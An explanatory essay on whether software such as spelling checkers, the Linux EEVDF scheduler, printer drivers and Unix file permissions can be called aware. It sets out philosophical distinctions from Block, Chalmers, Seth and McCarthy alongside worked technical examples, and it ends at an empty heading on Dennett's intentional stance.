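# Are operating systems, schedulers and spelling checkers aware of anything?

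## What would it mean for a program to be aware of something?

In the everyday sense, being aware of something means noticing it or knowing about it, as a driver is aware of the lorry behind. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what awareness consists of, and above all about whether it requires experience or only a certain way of handling information. An operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs, keeps records of open files and running programs and constantly acts on those records. This makes it a candidate for awareness if awareness is a matter of taking in information, keeping it and using it, but the case is far harder to make if awareness requires experience.

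Four kinds of program make good test cases. A spelling checker finds probable misspellings in a text. A process scheduler divides the processor's time among running programs. A device driver lets the operating system work a piece of hardware, such as a printer. A file-protection system stops users and programs from reading or changing files without permission. A thermostat, which turns heating on and off according to the temperature, is the simplest comparison. Engineers can read programs like the first four line by line, so people can agree on how they work and still disagree about whether they are aware.

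### Being conscious, and being conscious of something

People say that a patient is conscious, and they also say that a patient is conscious of a noise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual labels, which are intransitive consciousness for the first use, where there is no direct object, and transitive consciousness for the second. Berger's textbook chapter *Kinds of Consciousness* explains that a creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive to its surroundings. It is conscious of something, or aware of it, when it is mentally responsive to that thing, typically by perceiving it or thinking about it. For example, someone reading a page is conscious of the words but not of the wall behind the chair.

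Awareness and consciousness do not always occur together. Berger cites experiments in which sleeping people learned from recordings, and others in which a stimulus influenced people's behavior although they said they had not seen it. Because of the second effect, known as subliminal perception, some theorists doubt that being "conscious of" something is always a kind of consciousness.

The question about software is a transitive one, such as whether a spelling checker is aware of a misspelt word or a scheduler is aware of a waiting program. A yes would not by itself show that the spelling checker is conscious in the intransitive sense. That inference is usually safe with people, because people who notice things are generally awake and having experiences, but nobody has comparable background knowledge about programs. Berger's word "mentally" also matters more for programs than for people,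 because whether a program's response to a misspelling is mental at all is part of the dispute.

### One word, two uses

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably to mean experience. In this sense, asking whether a device driver is aware means asking whether it feels like anything to be one.

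The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, instead recommended keeping "consciousness" for experience and using the less loaded word "awareness" for abilities such as reacting to information, reporting it and using it to control behaviour. The neuroscientist Christof Koch used "awareness" in much this way in a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes. Koch proposed to leave subjective feelings aside and study visual awareness. His example was a person looking at a cappuccino, who can say that there is a cup with liquid in it and will reach out and take it when someone offers it.

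Ordinary English does not settle what "aware" means. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Ned Block (1995) called "conscious" and "aware" more or less synonymous, then gave an example in which they differ. Two people are deep in conversation, and at noon one of them realises that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block found it natural to say that this person was aware of the noise all along but became consciously aware of it only at noon. "Aware" here refers to the bare experience, whereas Chalmers's proposal, published the same year, uses it for the abilities and leaves the experience aside.

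Some recent work on artificial systems follows Chalmers. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) define awareness as a system's capacities to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action, and they make no claim about experience. Their precedent comes from aviation, where "situation awareness", a notion Mica Endsley formulated in 1988, means perceiving the relevant features of the surroundings, interpreting them and anticipating what may change. Specialists apply the term to whole teams without suggesting that the team has a group mind. Awareness in this sense is *functional awareness*, which depends only on what a system does with information.

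### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Block's paper also supplied the most widely used pair of terms in the field. One of them, *phenomenal consciousness*, means experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Block admitted that he could not define the term without circularity. On this view, people can only offer near-synonyms and point to examples.

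A state has *access consciousness* if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. In Berger's example, a friend asks for the salt. The hearer can conclude that the friend wants it, say "here you go" and pass it over, so the hearer's experience of the request is access-conscious.

Block argued that phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness are different concepts, even if they usually occur together. In the drill case, the noise is present in experience before noon but not yet available for reasoning or report. Block based the reverse case on blindsight, in which damage to the brain's primary visual area leaves people with part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. When asked to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, some of them guess reliably. Block then imagined a "superblindsighter" who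 has learned to prompt such guesses at will, so that the answer comes to mind without any visual experience. This person would have access consciousness of the line without phenomenal consciousness of it. No patient is known to be like this, and Block offered the case only to show that the combination is conceivable. Some researchers reject the division and reduce phenomenal consciousness to access, as Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024) describe in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*.

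Access consciousness is a more demanding notion than functional awareness, though both concern the use of information. The ordinary blindsight patient's brain registers the line and uses that information to steer the guess. Block nevertheless declined to count the guess as access, because the patient cannot reason from the information or act on it unprompted. He conceded that this was partly a choice about where to set the boundary, since access comes in degrees and kinds. Meertens and colleagues add that access consciousness means availability to a subject who does the reasoning and acting, whereas their notion of awareness requires no unified subject. An operating system is a large collection of cooperating programs with no obvious candidate for that subject, so the two definitions could easily give different results for it.

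### Functionalism and functional criteria

A *functional criterion* is a test for awareness stated in terms of causes, effects and uses of information, whatever the system is made of. "Function" here follows Chalmers's use of the word for any causal role that a system might play in producing behaviour, which need not be a designer's purpose. Meertens and colleagues' definition and Block's definition of access consciousness are both functional criteria.

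*Functionalism* is the much larger philosophical claim that what makes something a mental state is its role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. A valve can be plastic or metal as long as it controls the flow. Likewise, functionalists hold that a belief or a pain can occur in any material with the right organisation. Seth distinguishes a narrower version, computational functionalism, which is the view that some kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Seth doubts this and thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive.

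Someone can use a functional criterion for awareness without being a functionalist about experience. Chalmers is the clearest example. He holds that for abilities such as reporting one's internal states, explaining how a system performs the function leaves nothing more to explain. He compares this to genes, where someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". But someone can grant that a system discriminates, integrates and reports information, and still ask why any of this comes with experience, without misunderstanding the word "experience". So a program that meets a functional criterion has the kind of functional awareness that the criterion defines. Concluding that it also has experience requires a further premise, which functionalism would supply and its opponents reject.

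### Necessary, sufficient and minimal

A condition is *necessary* for awareness if nothing can be aware without meeting it, and *sufficient* if anything that meets it is aware. For example, Block calls the three conditions in his definition of access consciousness "together sufficient, but not all necessary". A state that meets all three is access-conscious, but readiness for use in speech is not necessary, because Block wanted to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot talk, have access-conscious states.

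If a spelling checker fails a necessary condition for awareness, it is not aware, but meeting the condition does not show that it is. Meeting a sufficient condition would show that it is aware, though failing one would leave the question open.

A *minimal* criterion sets the bar as low as its author thinks it can go. The word can describe either necessary or sufficient conditions. A minimal necessary condition is the least that anything aware must do. Minimally sufficient conditions are enough together, but would not be if any one were dropped. According to Seth, nobody can definitively say whether AI systems are conscious, because researchers have reached no consensus on the minimally sufficient conditions for consciousness.

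Evers and colleagues start from a minimal definition in clinical medicine, on which awareness is the capacity to process information, hold it in short-term memory and possibly retrieve it intentionally from long-term memory. They object that this does not separate awareness from unconscious processing. Their own minimal necessary condition is the intentional use of information to achieve goals, which requires more than simple input-output processing. They consider a robot that switches between two ways of choosing actions, one slow and based on predicted consequences, the other quick and habitual. They find no sign that the robot acts from any drive of its own, so they decline to call its behaviour intentional. Yet they also say that its ability to select information relevant to a goal may justify attributing to it "at least an important dimension of awareness", so it is unclear how strictly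 they hold to their condition. They also do not keep experience wholly out of the definition, since they allow that intentional use of information may itself suggest some subjective experience.

*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also separates awareness from consciousness, but defines it as the capacity to represent and reason about one's own states and capabilities as well as the surrounding environment. A system could store and use information towards a goal, as Meertens and colleagues require, without reasoning about itself. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley describe a minimal sense of awareness that involves little more than having and using information about something. "Functional awareness" therefore covers several criteria, and a verdict on a program means little unless we know which one was used.

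### Information and virtual machines

Most of these definitions mention information, a word with two technical senses. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information is a statistical measure of uncertainty, and Seth points out that one can apply this measure to almost anything without assuming that the thing processes information. *Semantic information* is information about something, and it can be true or false. For example, a scheduler's record that a program is waiting for the disk is about that program, and the record is false if the wait is over.

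Sloman uses the phrase *virtual machine* broadly, to mean a running program described in terms of the things it works with. A spelling checker is described in terms of words, a scheduler in terms of waiting programs, and a file-protection system in terms of files, users and permissions. A description of the computer's circuits and voltages would include none of these. Computer engineers often use the phrase more narrowly, for software that imitates a whole computer.

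### Passing a test, and what to call the test

Whether a program meets a stated criterion for awareness is a separate question from whether the criterion deserves that name. One can answer the first question by examining what the program stores, what changes those records and what the records affect, but this won't answer the second. Two engineers could agree on every detail of how a file-protection system uses its records and still disagree about whether using records that way is awareness.

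Two referees of Block's 1995 paper disagreed about what the word "consciousness" should name. One thought it should name access, and that using it for experience caused confusion. The other could not see why access, which looked like plain information processing, should count as consciousness at all. Block denied that this was merely a quarrel over words, because everyone tends to use "conscious" in both ways and to slide between them without noticing. Chalmers complained of the same slide in papers that open with the mystery of experience, explain something like the ability to report one's internal states, and then announce progress on consciousness.

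Stipulating a meaning for "awareness" prevents some of this confusion, and Meertens and colleagues recommend the word partly because it carries less baggage than "access consciousness". But a reader who shares Seth's usage will still take "the operating system is aware of its files" as a claim about experience, however the writer defined the word. A definition also cannot settle whether the experience is there. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, assumes that people who expect conscious machines and people who expect machines that only seem conscious disagree about more than how to apply a term.

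## What do a spelling checker, a scheduler, a device driver and a file-protection system do with information?

Four ordinary examples are enough to show how such software handles information: a textbook spelling checker, the current Linux scheduler, a driver for a simple printer, and Unix-style file permissions. Linux is an operating system whose source code anyone can read. It runs most web servers and, as the core of Android, most phones.

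### The spelling checker

*Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the classic spelling checker, which looks up each string of letters in a dictionary and flags any string that is missing, such as "graffe". This test is unreliable when the dictionary is small. One with 100,000 words contained only 73% of the different words in a collection of web searches and lacked "google" and "multiplayer".

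To suggest a correction, the program tries every way of adding, removing or replacing one letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters, and keeps the results that are in the dictionary. The smallest number of such changes that turns one string into another is the *edit distance* between them. Most misspellings are one change away from the intended word, so a simple checker tries only single changes.

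The program then ranks the candidates. Call the typed string x and a candidate word w. The program needs the w with the highest P(w|x), which is the probability that the writer meant w, given that x is on the page. That is hard to estimate directly, but Bayes' rule breaks it into easier parts:

P(w|x) = P(x|w) × P(w) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the word w with the largest P(w) × P(x|w). P(w) is how common the word is. P(x|w) is the probability that someone who means to type w types x instead, which engineers estimate from collections of past errors.

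Jurafsky and Martin use the string "acress" as a worked example. They take word frequencies from about 404 million words of English and error frequencies from a 1990 study by Kernighan and colleagues.

| Candidate w | Slip that would produce "acress" | P(w) | P(x given w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | e typed for o | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 |
| actress | t left out | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 |
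| acres | extra s, in either of two places | 0.0000318 | 0.0000321 or 0.0000342 | about 1 for each place |
| access | r typed for c | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 |
| caress | ca typed as ac | 0.00000170 | 0.00000164 | 0.0028 |
| cress | extra a at the start | 0.000000544 | 0.00000144 | 0.00078 |

"Across" scores slightly higher than "actress". It is about thirteen times as common, but typists are about thirteen times as likely to leave out a t after c as to type e for o, so the two effects nearly cancel.

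But "across" is wrong. The writer was describing a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her. The program has to estimate P(w) from the neighbouring words as well, and Jurafsky and Martin do this with counts of adjacent pairs. The two candidates are equally likely to follow "versatile", but the probability that "whose" comes next is 0.001 after "actress" and only 0.000006 after "across". With these figures in the product, "actress" scores more than two thousand times as high as "across". The program has information about which words tend to appear next to each other, but none about acting or praise.

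Looking words up in a dictionary also misses errors that are real words, as in "fifteen minuets". In studies, these make up between 25% and 40% of all spelling errors. To catch them, the program has to treat every word as a possible mistake and compare it with similarly spelled words. For example, with the error rate set at one word in twenty, "the" scores about 35 times as high as "thew", a rare word for muscular strength, in the phrase "two of thew". A checker that always chose the higher-scoring word would keep replacing unusual names with common words, so carefully designed systems propose a change only when the new word outscores the typed one by a fixed margin.

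Many checkers now use neural language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model can supply a better P(w), since it estimates how likely a word is from the whole passage, not just the word on either side. Other systems skip the formula and use a network trained on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, which produces the corrected sentence directly, often with changes to the grammar too. A general-purpose chatbot will do the same on request. These systems need no separate dictionary or table of slips, so an engineer cannot point to the entry that made the program prefer "actress". Dictionary checkers are still used, for instance in Firefox, and they make the clearer test case because people can inspect every step.

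### The process scheduler

A computer usually has many more running programs than processors, so the programs take turns, often for a few thousandths of a second at a time. The scheduler chooses which one runs next. In Linux, the unit of scheduling is called a *task*, and the scheduler is designed to divide processor time fairly among most tasks.

Since version 6.6, released in 2023, Linux has done this with Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First (EEVDF), which the kernel documentation describes on its *EEVDF Scheduler* page. EEVDF replaced the Completely Fair Scheduler, which dated from 2007. The older scheduler's documentation is still in circulation, but its account of how Linux picks a task no longer matches the code, as Zhan (2026) points out in *docs/scheduler*, a correction proposed in July 2026.

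Corbet (2023), in *An EEVDF CPU scheduler for Linux*, explains the idea with five equal programs competing for one processor. Over a second, each should get 200 milliseconds (ms), but in practice some get more and some get less. A program's *lag* is the time it should have had minus the time it has had. Only programs whose lag is zero or more are *eligible* to run, so one that has had too much time must wait.

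Fair shares can be unequal because each task has a weight, which depends on its "nice" value. This setting ranges from −20 to 19, and a "nicer" program leaves more time for the others. *Question about sched_prio_to_weight values* (Poli, 2019) reproduces the table of weights from the Linux source code, in which a nice value of 0 gives a weight of 1024 and a nice value of 5 gives 335. Each step changes the weight by a factor of about 1.25.

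To compare tasks of different weights, the scheduler keeps a *virtual runtime* for each one, which is the time the task has spent on the processor, scaled by its weight. One millisecond of running adds 1 ms to the virtual runtime of a task with weight 1024, but about 3.06 ms (1024 divided by 335) to that of a task with weight 335. Keeping the virtual runtimes roughly equal therefore gives the heavier task about three times as much processor time.

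Zijlstra (2023), in *sched/fair*, the change that brought the method into Linux, gives the formula for lag as

lag = w × (V − v)

where w is the task's weight, v is its virtual runtime and V is the weighted average of all the competing tasks' virtual runtimes. A task is therefore eligible when its virtual runtime is no higher than the average.

If several tasks are eligible, the scheduler runs the one with the earliest *virtual deadline*. This is the virtual time when the task becomes eligible, plus r/w, where r is the turn length it requests. According to Zhan (2026), the default turn in *sched/fair* is 0.70 ms on a computer with one processor and longer on computers with more.

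Now take two tasks on one processor, A with weight 1024 and B with weight 335. Both always have work to do. A should get 1024/1359 of the time, or 75.3%, and B should get 335/1359, or 24.7%. Suppose they start level, and each uses the whole of every 0.70 ms turn. One turn adds 0.70 to A's virtual runtime and 2.14 to B's. (Real Linux gives newly started tasks a shorter first deadline, which makes no difference to the shares.)

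| Turn | A's virtual runtime | B's virtual runtime | Average V | Eligible tasks and their deadlines | Scheduler runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (0.70), B (2.14) | A |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.53 | B (2.14) | B |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.14 | 1.05 | A (1.40) | A |
| 4 | 1.40 | 2.14 | 1.58 | A (2.10) | A |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 2.11 | A (2.80) | A |
| 6 | 2.80 | 2.14 | 2.64 | B (4.28) | B |

At the start both tasks are eligible, and A goes first because its deadline is earlier. A should have had 0.53 ms of that first turn but had all 0.70 ms, so it is 0.17 ms over its share and B is 0.17 ms short. A is therefore not eligible, and B runs. A then has three turns before B's next one, and this pattern repeats, giving A 75% of the turns. The remaining fraction of a percent of A's share comes from an extra turn every seventeen or eighteen rounds.

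A program that needs quick responses can request shorter turns, which bring its deadline closer without increasing its share of processor time. In a simulation for the blog post *EEVDF*, five equal tasks competed for one processor. When one task cut its request from 0.7 ms to 0.1 ms, its longest wait fell from 2.8 ms to 0.7 ms, and its share stayed at about 20% because it had 400 short turns instead of 58 longer ones.

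These calculations ignore what a task is for. The scheduler treats a video call and a forgotten backup the same if they have the same weight and the same request. It does use some other facts about tasks when it spreads them over several processors. *Scheduler updates for v7.2* (Molnar, 2026) describes an addition meant to keep tasks that share data on processors that share a cache, a small store of fast memory.

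### The device driver

On early computers, each program had its own routines for operating the card reader or the printer. The University of Auckland's *Onwards and Upwards*, a chapter on the history of operating systems, explains that this became unmanageable once several programs shared a machine. Operating systems took charge of the devices, and processors gained a supervisor mode, the only mode in which the instructions that control devices work. To use a device, an ordinary program now has to make a *system call*, an instruction that passes control to a fixed place in the operating system, along with a code for the action the program needs.

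A device driver is the part of the operating system that contains the instructions for operating one kind of device. A simple example is the driver for a printer on the old parallel port, which accepts one character at a time. When a program makes a system call to print some text, the operating system copies the text into a *buffer*, an area of memory for data in transit. The driver then reads the printer's *status register*, a few on-off signals with fixed meanings such as "busy" and "out of paper". If the printer is ready, the driver sends the first character.

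Printers are far slower than processors, so a program that kept the processor while waiting for the printer would waste processor time. The operating system therefore marks the program's process as sleeping, and the scheduler runs something else. Once the printer has dealt with the character, it sends an *interrupt*, an electrical signal that makes the processor break off its current work and run a routine in the driver. This routine reads the status register again and sends the next character. When the buffer is empty, the driver "wakes" the process, meaning that it changes the process's record from sleeping to ready and puts it back among the tasks waiting for the processor, where the scheduler determines when it will run.

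Modern disks and network cards can copy whole blocks of data to or from memory on their own, and they may send one interrupt for a large batch. The driver still checks what happened, passes the data on and wakes whatever was waiting for it.

The Linux driver for parallel-port printers writes messages to the system's log. If the out-of-paper signal is on, it logs that the printer is out of paper. Otherwise, if the printer is offline, it logs that. If the printer signals an error and neither explanation applies, it logs that the printer is "on fire". This is an old programmers' joke. The driver has no information about fire, only a signal that something is wrong and two other signals that rule out the usual causes. The wording of a program's messages is thus a poor guide to what its records are about. A better guide is what sets each signal and what the driver does in response.

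### The file-protection system

File protection has to control different kinds of access separately. According to the University of Auckland chapter, people may need to read a file without changing it, or to run a program without copying it. In the traditional Unix scheme, each file's record lists an owner, a group of users and nine yes-or-no permissions, which determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else can read, write or run the file. Every process carries *credentials*, mainly the ID numbers of the user it acts for and of that user's groups.

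Suppose Ana owns a file of salaries whose group is "payroll". Ana may read and write the file, members of payroll may only read it, and nobody else has any access. Ben, who is in payroll, opens the file in an editor and tries to save a change. The editor makes a system call to open the file for writing. The operating system compares the user number in the editor's credentials with the number of the file's owner, and they differ. It then compares the group numbers and finds a match, so it checks the group's permissions, which allow only reading. It refuses the call and returns an error code, which the editor displays as "permission denied".

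The comparison stops at the first match, so if Ana removes the owner's permission to read but leaves the group's in place, she cannot read the file and Ben still can. An administrator's processes are exempt from most of these checks. An administrator can set Linux to log each refusal with the time, user, program and file. Otherwise, a refusal usually leaves no lasting record.

Aaron Sloman has pointed out that an operating system has the ability to refuse a forbidden request even if nobody ever makes one. Philosophers call an ability like this a *disposition*. A glass that never leaves its padded box is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Likewise, the stored permissions and the code that consults them make it true that the system would stop Ben if he tried to change the salaries, even if he never tries.

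A computer's history may not reveal whether it has such abilities. Suppose two computers are identical except that one has been altered so that it makes all the usual comparisons but never acts on a negative result. As long as nobody makes a forbidden request, the two do exactly the same things, even though only one protects its files. An engineer can find out which one only by reading the code or attempting something forbidden. Similarly, the spelling checker can correct "acress" even if nobody ever types it. Meertens and colleagues define awareness by a system's capacities, and under such a definition these abilities count whether or not anything triggers them.

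### How far the information reaches

The four programs differ in what their information concerns, how long it lasts and where it can go.

| | What it is about | How long it lasts | What else can use it | What it changes | Anything about the program itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | Strings in the text, common words, common slips | A flag lasts until the text changes; the dictionary lasts for years | Mainly the editor that displays the text | Underlining, suggestions, sometimes the text | Very little |
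| Scheduler | Processor time that each task has had and should have had | Figures change at every turn and disappear when the task ends | Other parts of the operating system; monitoring tools | Which task runs, and when | A warning if its own selection fails |
| Device driver | The state of a device and the data in transit | A status reading until the next one; data until delivery | The scheduler and the processes that use the device | What the device does; which processes are ready | Unfinished requests; the last fault it logged |
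| File protection | Owners, permissions, and whom each process acts for | Permissions survive a restart; credentials end with the process | Any part of the system that opens files; administrators | Whether a request succeeds | Rules for its own files; a log of refusals |

When a task that has used more than its share of processor time goes to sleep, the Linux scheduler leaves it in the queue and lets its negative lag, the record of that overuse, fade gradually. According to the kernel documentation, this prevents the task from erasing the lag by sleeping briefly. Unix-like systems normally check file permissions when a process opens a file, not each time it reads from it. If Ana removes Ben's access to the salaries file a second after his editor has opened it, the editor can go on reading it until it closes the file.

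Information moves easily between some parts of a computer and hardly at all between others. When the driver detects that a printer has finished, this leads directly to a change in the scheduler's queue. Zijlstra's code can also print a list of tasks for engineers, with an E beside each eligible task and an N beside the rest. The spelling checker normally can't access any of this. An ordinary program works with a simplified picture of the computer. According to the University of Auckland chapter, that picture contains no sign of the operating system's code or of other people's programs. The scheduler may stop the spelling checker halfway through a word and run a dozen other tasks, and the checker's own records won't show the interruption unless the checker consults a clock.

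Most of the information in the table can be false, which is part of what makes it semantic information. A faulty cable can set the out-of-paper signal when the tray is full. If a thief logs in with Ben's password, the credentials of the thief's processes will identify them as Ben's. Permissions are a partial exception, because they set what the system will allow rather than report an independent fact. Even if Ana set them carelessly, the system will still enforce them. Even a thermostat has both kinds of record, since its temperature reading can be wrong in a way that its target setting cannot.

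The last column of the table contains very little. The scheduler is not a task, so it has no entry in its own queue. Zijlstra's code does check whether it has failed to find an eligible task, which should not happen. If it has, it logs "EEVDF scheduling fail, picking leftmost" and runs the task with the lowest virtual runtime. The file-protection system stores its list of users in a file and applies its rules to that file as it would to any other. Engineers can estimate the frequency of slips by running the spelling checker on a list of misspellings, counting the slips that its corrections imply, and repeating the process with the new counts. The checker's output thus shapes its later behaviour, but nothing in the counts marks them as the checker's own work, and it would use figures from any other source in the same way.

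### Where the spelling errors are

Sloman (2011) uses a spelling checker in *Evolution* to illustrate how programs relate to hardware. Someone who opened a computer and examined it with the best physical instruments would find no characters, words or spelling errors. According to Sloman, this is because the document exists in a virtual machine, in the broad sense of a running program described in its own terms.

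A typical computer stores the string "acress" as six numbers, 97, 99, 114, 101, 115 and 115, each of them a pattern of electrical states. Someone who knows the code can work out the letters from the numbers, but not whether the string is a misspelling, because that depends on the checker's dictionary. If the writer takes a job at a company named Acress and adds the name to the dictionary, the checker will stop flagging the string, although the numbers have not changed.

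The hardware can also change while the spelling error stays the same. Sloman wrote the paper at home in an editor that ran on a remote university computer. Running the editor on the home computer instead would have changed almost everything physical about the process, but not the correct description of what happened to the document. The core of the editor's code had hardly changed in nearly 25 years, although the machines it ran on had changed a great deal.

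Descriptions in terms of words and pages also help explain events. A correction that lengthens a word can push text onto the next line, and the effect can spread until every later page is different. Someone who asks why page 12 has changed will learn more from hearing about the correction than from a list of voltages. Sloman takes these to be real causal connections within the virtual machine, and argues that the concepts needed to describe them cannot be defined in physical terms. This is more controversial, and a critic can reply that each step is also a physical event, and that talk of words and pages is a convenient summary of a very long physical description. But the critic can still accept that a person with only the voltages, and no knowledge of the program, would have no practical way to find the misspelling. Failing to find information in a spelling checker with a voltmeter is therefore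 no evidence that it is missing, and an engineer who wants to know what information the checker has must look at its strings, dictionary and rankings.

Even at the right level, we don't find everything that people mean by a spelling error. Jurafsky and Martin count "across" as the wrong answer because the writer meant "actress", but the computer has no record of what the writer meant. It has a string that is missing from a dictionary and a list of words with scores. People who say that the checker "thinks you meant *actress*" are adding an interpretation to those records, but the interpretation predicts quite well what the checker will do next.

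## Why do people say that thermostats and operating systems believe things?

People say that a system believes, wants or knows something because the description explains or predicts what the system does. Such a description is called an *ascription*, as when someone says that a spelling checker "thinks you meant *actress*". In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an example from the instructions for an electric blanket. They warned that a control left on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy held that such descriptions could be correct as well as convenient if people followed some rules.

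### McCarthy's rules

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy wrote that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

Someone with a program's complete code could in principle work out what it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gave six reasons for mentioning them anyway, and acknowledged that all six come from limits on what people can find out. People usually cannot observe a program's state, even if they have the code. Simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. Ascribed beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations would yield, and they may be easier to follow than the code. They are also likely to be close to what the designer had in mind,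 so an engineer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and look only for the record behind it. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy wrote B(s,p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. B is a *predicate*, a rule that assigns true or false to each pair of a state and a sentence. For a spelling checker, s could be the contents of its memory at some moment and p could be "*acress* is not a word". The person describing the machine chooses the language of the sentences, and nothing inside the machine has to resemble them. This lets people discuss the beliefs of dogs, corporations and operating systems without assuming that they use English.

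Anyone can invent a B for any machine, so McCarthy needed a way to tell good ones from bad. He thought it impossible to write a single formula that would pick out the beliefs of every machine in every environment. Instead he proposed a test for candidate predicates, β(W,M,B), which is true if B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in the world W. "Good" here means that the account fits our idea of what such a machine would believe, and the beliefs themselves may be false. These are the criteria:

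- The beliefs include fairly obvious consequences of one another.
- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones or arrive as messages or observations, and the whole set does not change too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Some of them express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless lying would serve one of its goals.
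- Where appropriate, the account includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs and knowledge.
- The account is economical. If B1 ascribes only some of the beliefs that B2 ascribes but explains the machine's behaviour and internal changes equally well, B1 is better. A stone therefore gets no beliefs.

Ascribing a belief to a spelling checker is useful only if it helps explain what the checker does. Suppose we say it believes that "acress" is not a word and that "actress" is the most likely replacement. We could add that it believes the writer is praising a performer, but this would explain nothing more about what the checker does, so the shorter description is better. It is harder to judge whether the checker believes "the writer meant *actress*", because that predicts the same correction as "*actress* is the most likely replacement".

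McCarthy kept the criteria vague on purpose and expected few serious ties between accounts of what a machine believes. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. If several accounts are reasonably good, a machine believes p only if all of them include that belief. By that rule, the spelling checker does not believe that the writer meant "actress" if an equally good account leaves that belief out. Very simple programs may be like very short cryptograms, with too little behaviour to settle which account is right.

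The criteria can also conflict. When the printer driver reports "on fire", the rule about assertions supports saying that it believes there is a fire. But nothing else the driver does depends on whether there is a fire, so a better account leaves that belief out.

### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that acts when the room is a degree above or below its setting. With a setting of 20 degrees, it works like this:

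| Room temperature | Ascribed belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 19° or lower | The room is too cold | Turns the heating on |
| Between 19° and 21° | The room is OK | Leaves the heating as it is |
| 21° or higher | The room is too hot | Turns the heating off |

McCarthy also ascribed one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK. This account meets the criteria that apply, because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that serve the goal.

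McCarthy's 1979 paper ascribes no other beliefs to the thermostat. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on. At 20 degrees it believes "the room is OK" whether the furnace is running or idle. It does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. It also does not need to understand the concept "too cold", because the words "the room is too cold" are in the language of the person describing it.

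McCarthy considered a second account, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was not sure which account was better, but the second can describe a thermostat whose faulty thermometer makes it believe that the room is at 17 degrees when it is at 20.

McCarthy conceded that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he had chosen the example partly as a provocation. One modest advantage of doing so is that the same three beliefs fit thermostats with very different mechanisms. Thinking in terms of beliefs also helped him when the upstairs of his house became too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat might have wrongly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't",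 because a valve was stuck. The system didn't know it had failed, so it could neither report the problem nor work around it.

A machine's complexity does not determine whether people ascribe beliefs to it. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and perhaps also to a computer's hardware without its programs. He did not explain why, but the criteria suggest it is because most of a car's parts in 1979 passed on force from the engine or the driver, and few registered a fact and acted on it to reach a goal. A modern car that brakes for obstacles has parts that do this, so the remark no longer holds for every car.

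McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to something as simple as a thermostat by comparing it to counting. Nobody needs a number system to deal with one object or none, but arithmetic works best if it includes zero and one. In McCarthy's 1983 article, the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero.

The 1979 paper also explains awareness as belief in certain sentences, and self-awareness as belief in sentences about oneself. In this functional sense, a thermostat that believes the room is too cold is aware that the room is too cold.

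### The system that will not run a program

Ascribing beliefs is more useful for larger programs. In the 1970s, *time-sharing systems* divided one computer among many users, as operating systems still do on shared machines. Engineers modified these systems for years, and the people who repaired them often hadn't written them. McCarthy thought a repairer could often work with a description of the system in terms of beliefs.

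Suppose a user complains that the system will not run a program. McCarthy listed four beliefs the system might have that could explain this, and said that people can often test such hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works. The records and tests below illustrate how someone might do so.

| The system may believe that... | Record that might be wrong | Possible test |
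|---|---|---|
| the user does not want to run anything | The list of waiting requests | Submit the request again |
| the user has only just had a turn | The time of the last turn | See whether the program runs after a long wait |
| the user's quota is exhausted | The total of computer time used | Raise the quota |
| the program needs something unavailable | A device's "in use" mark | Submit a version that does not need the device |

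The 1983 article adds that the person who wrote the system might be able to translate such beliefs into statements about the computer's memory, but that most users, even professional programmers, could not.

One of these beliefs translates fairly exactly into the terms of the current Linux scheduler. "The system believes this task has just had its turn" becomes "this task's virtual runtime is above the average". The second version is more informative because the figures show how far above, but the first would also have made sense to someone using a different scheduler in 1979. File protection gives another example of a useful false belief. If a thief has logged in with Ben's password, "the system believes the thief is Ben" correctly predicts which files the thief can open.

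### Dennett's intentional stance

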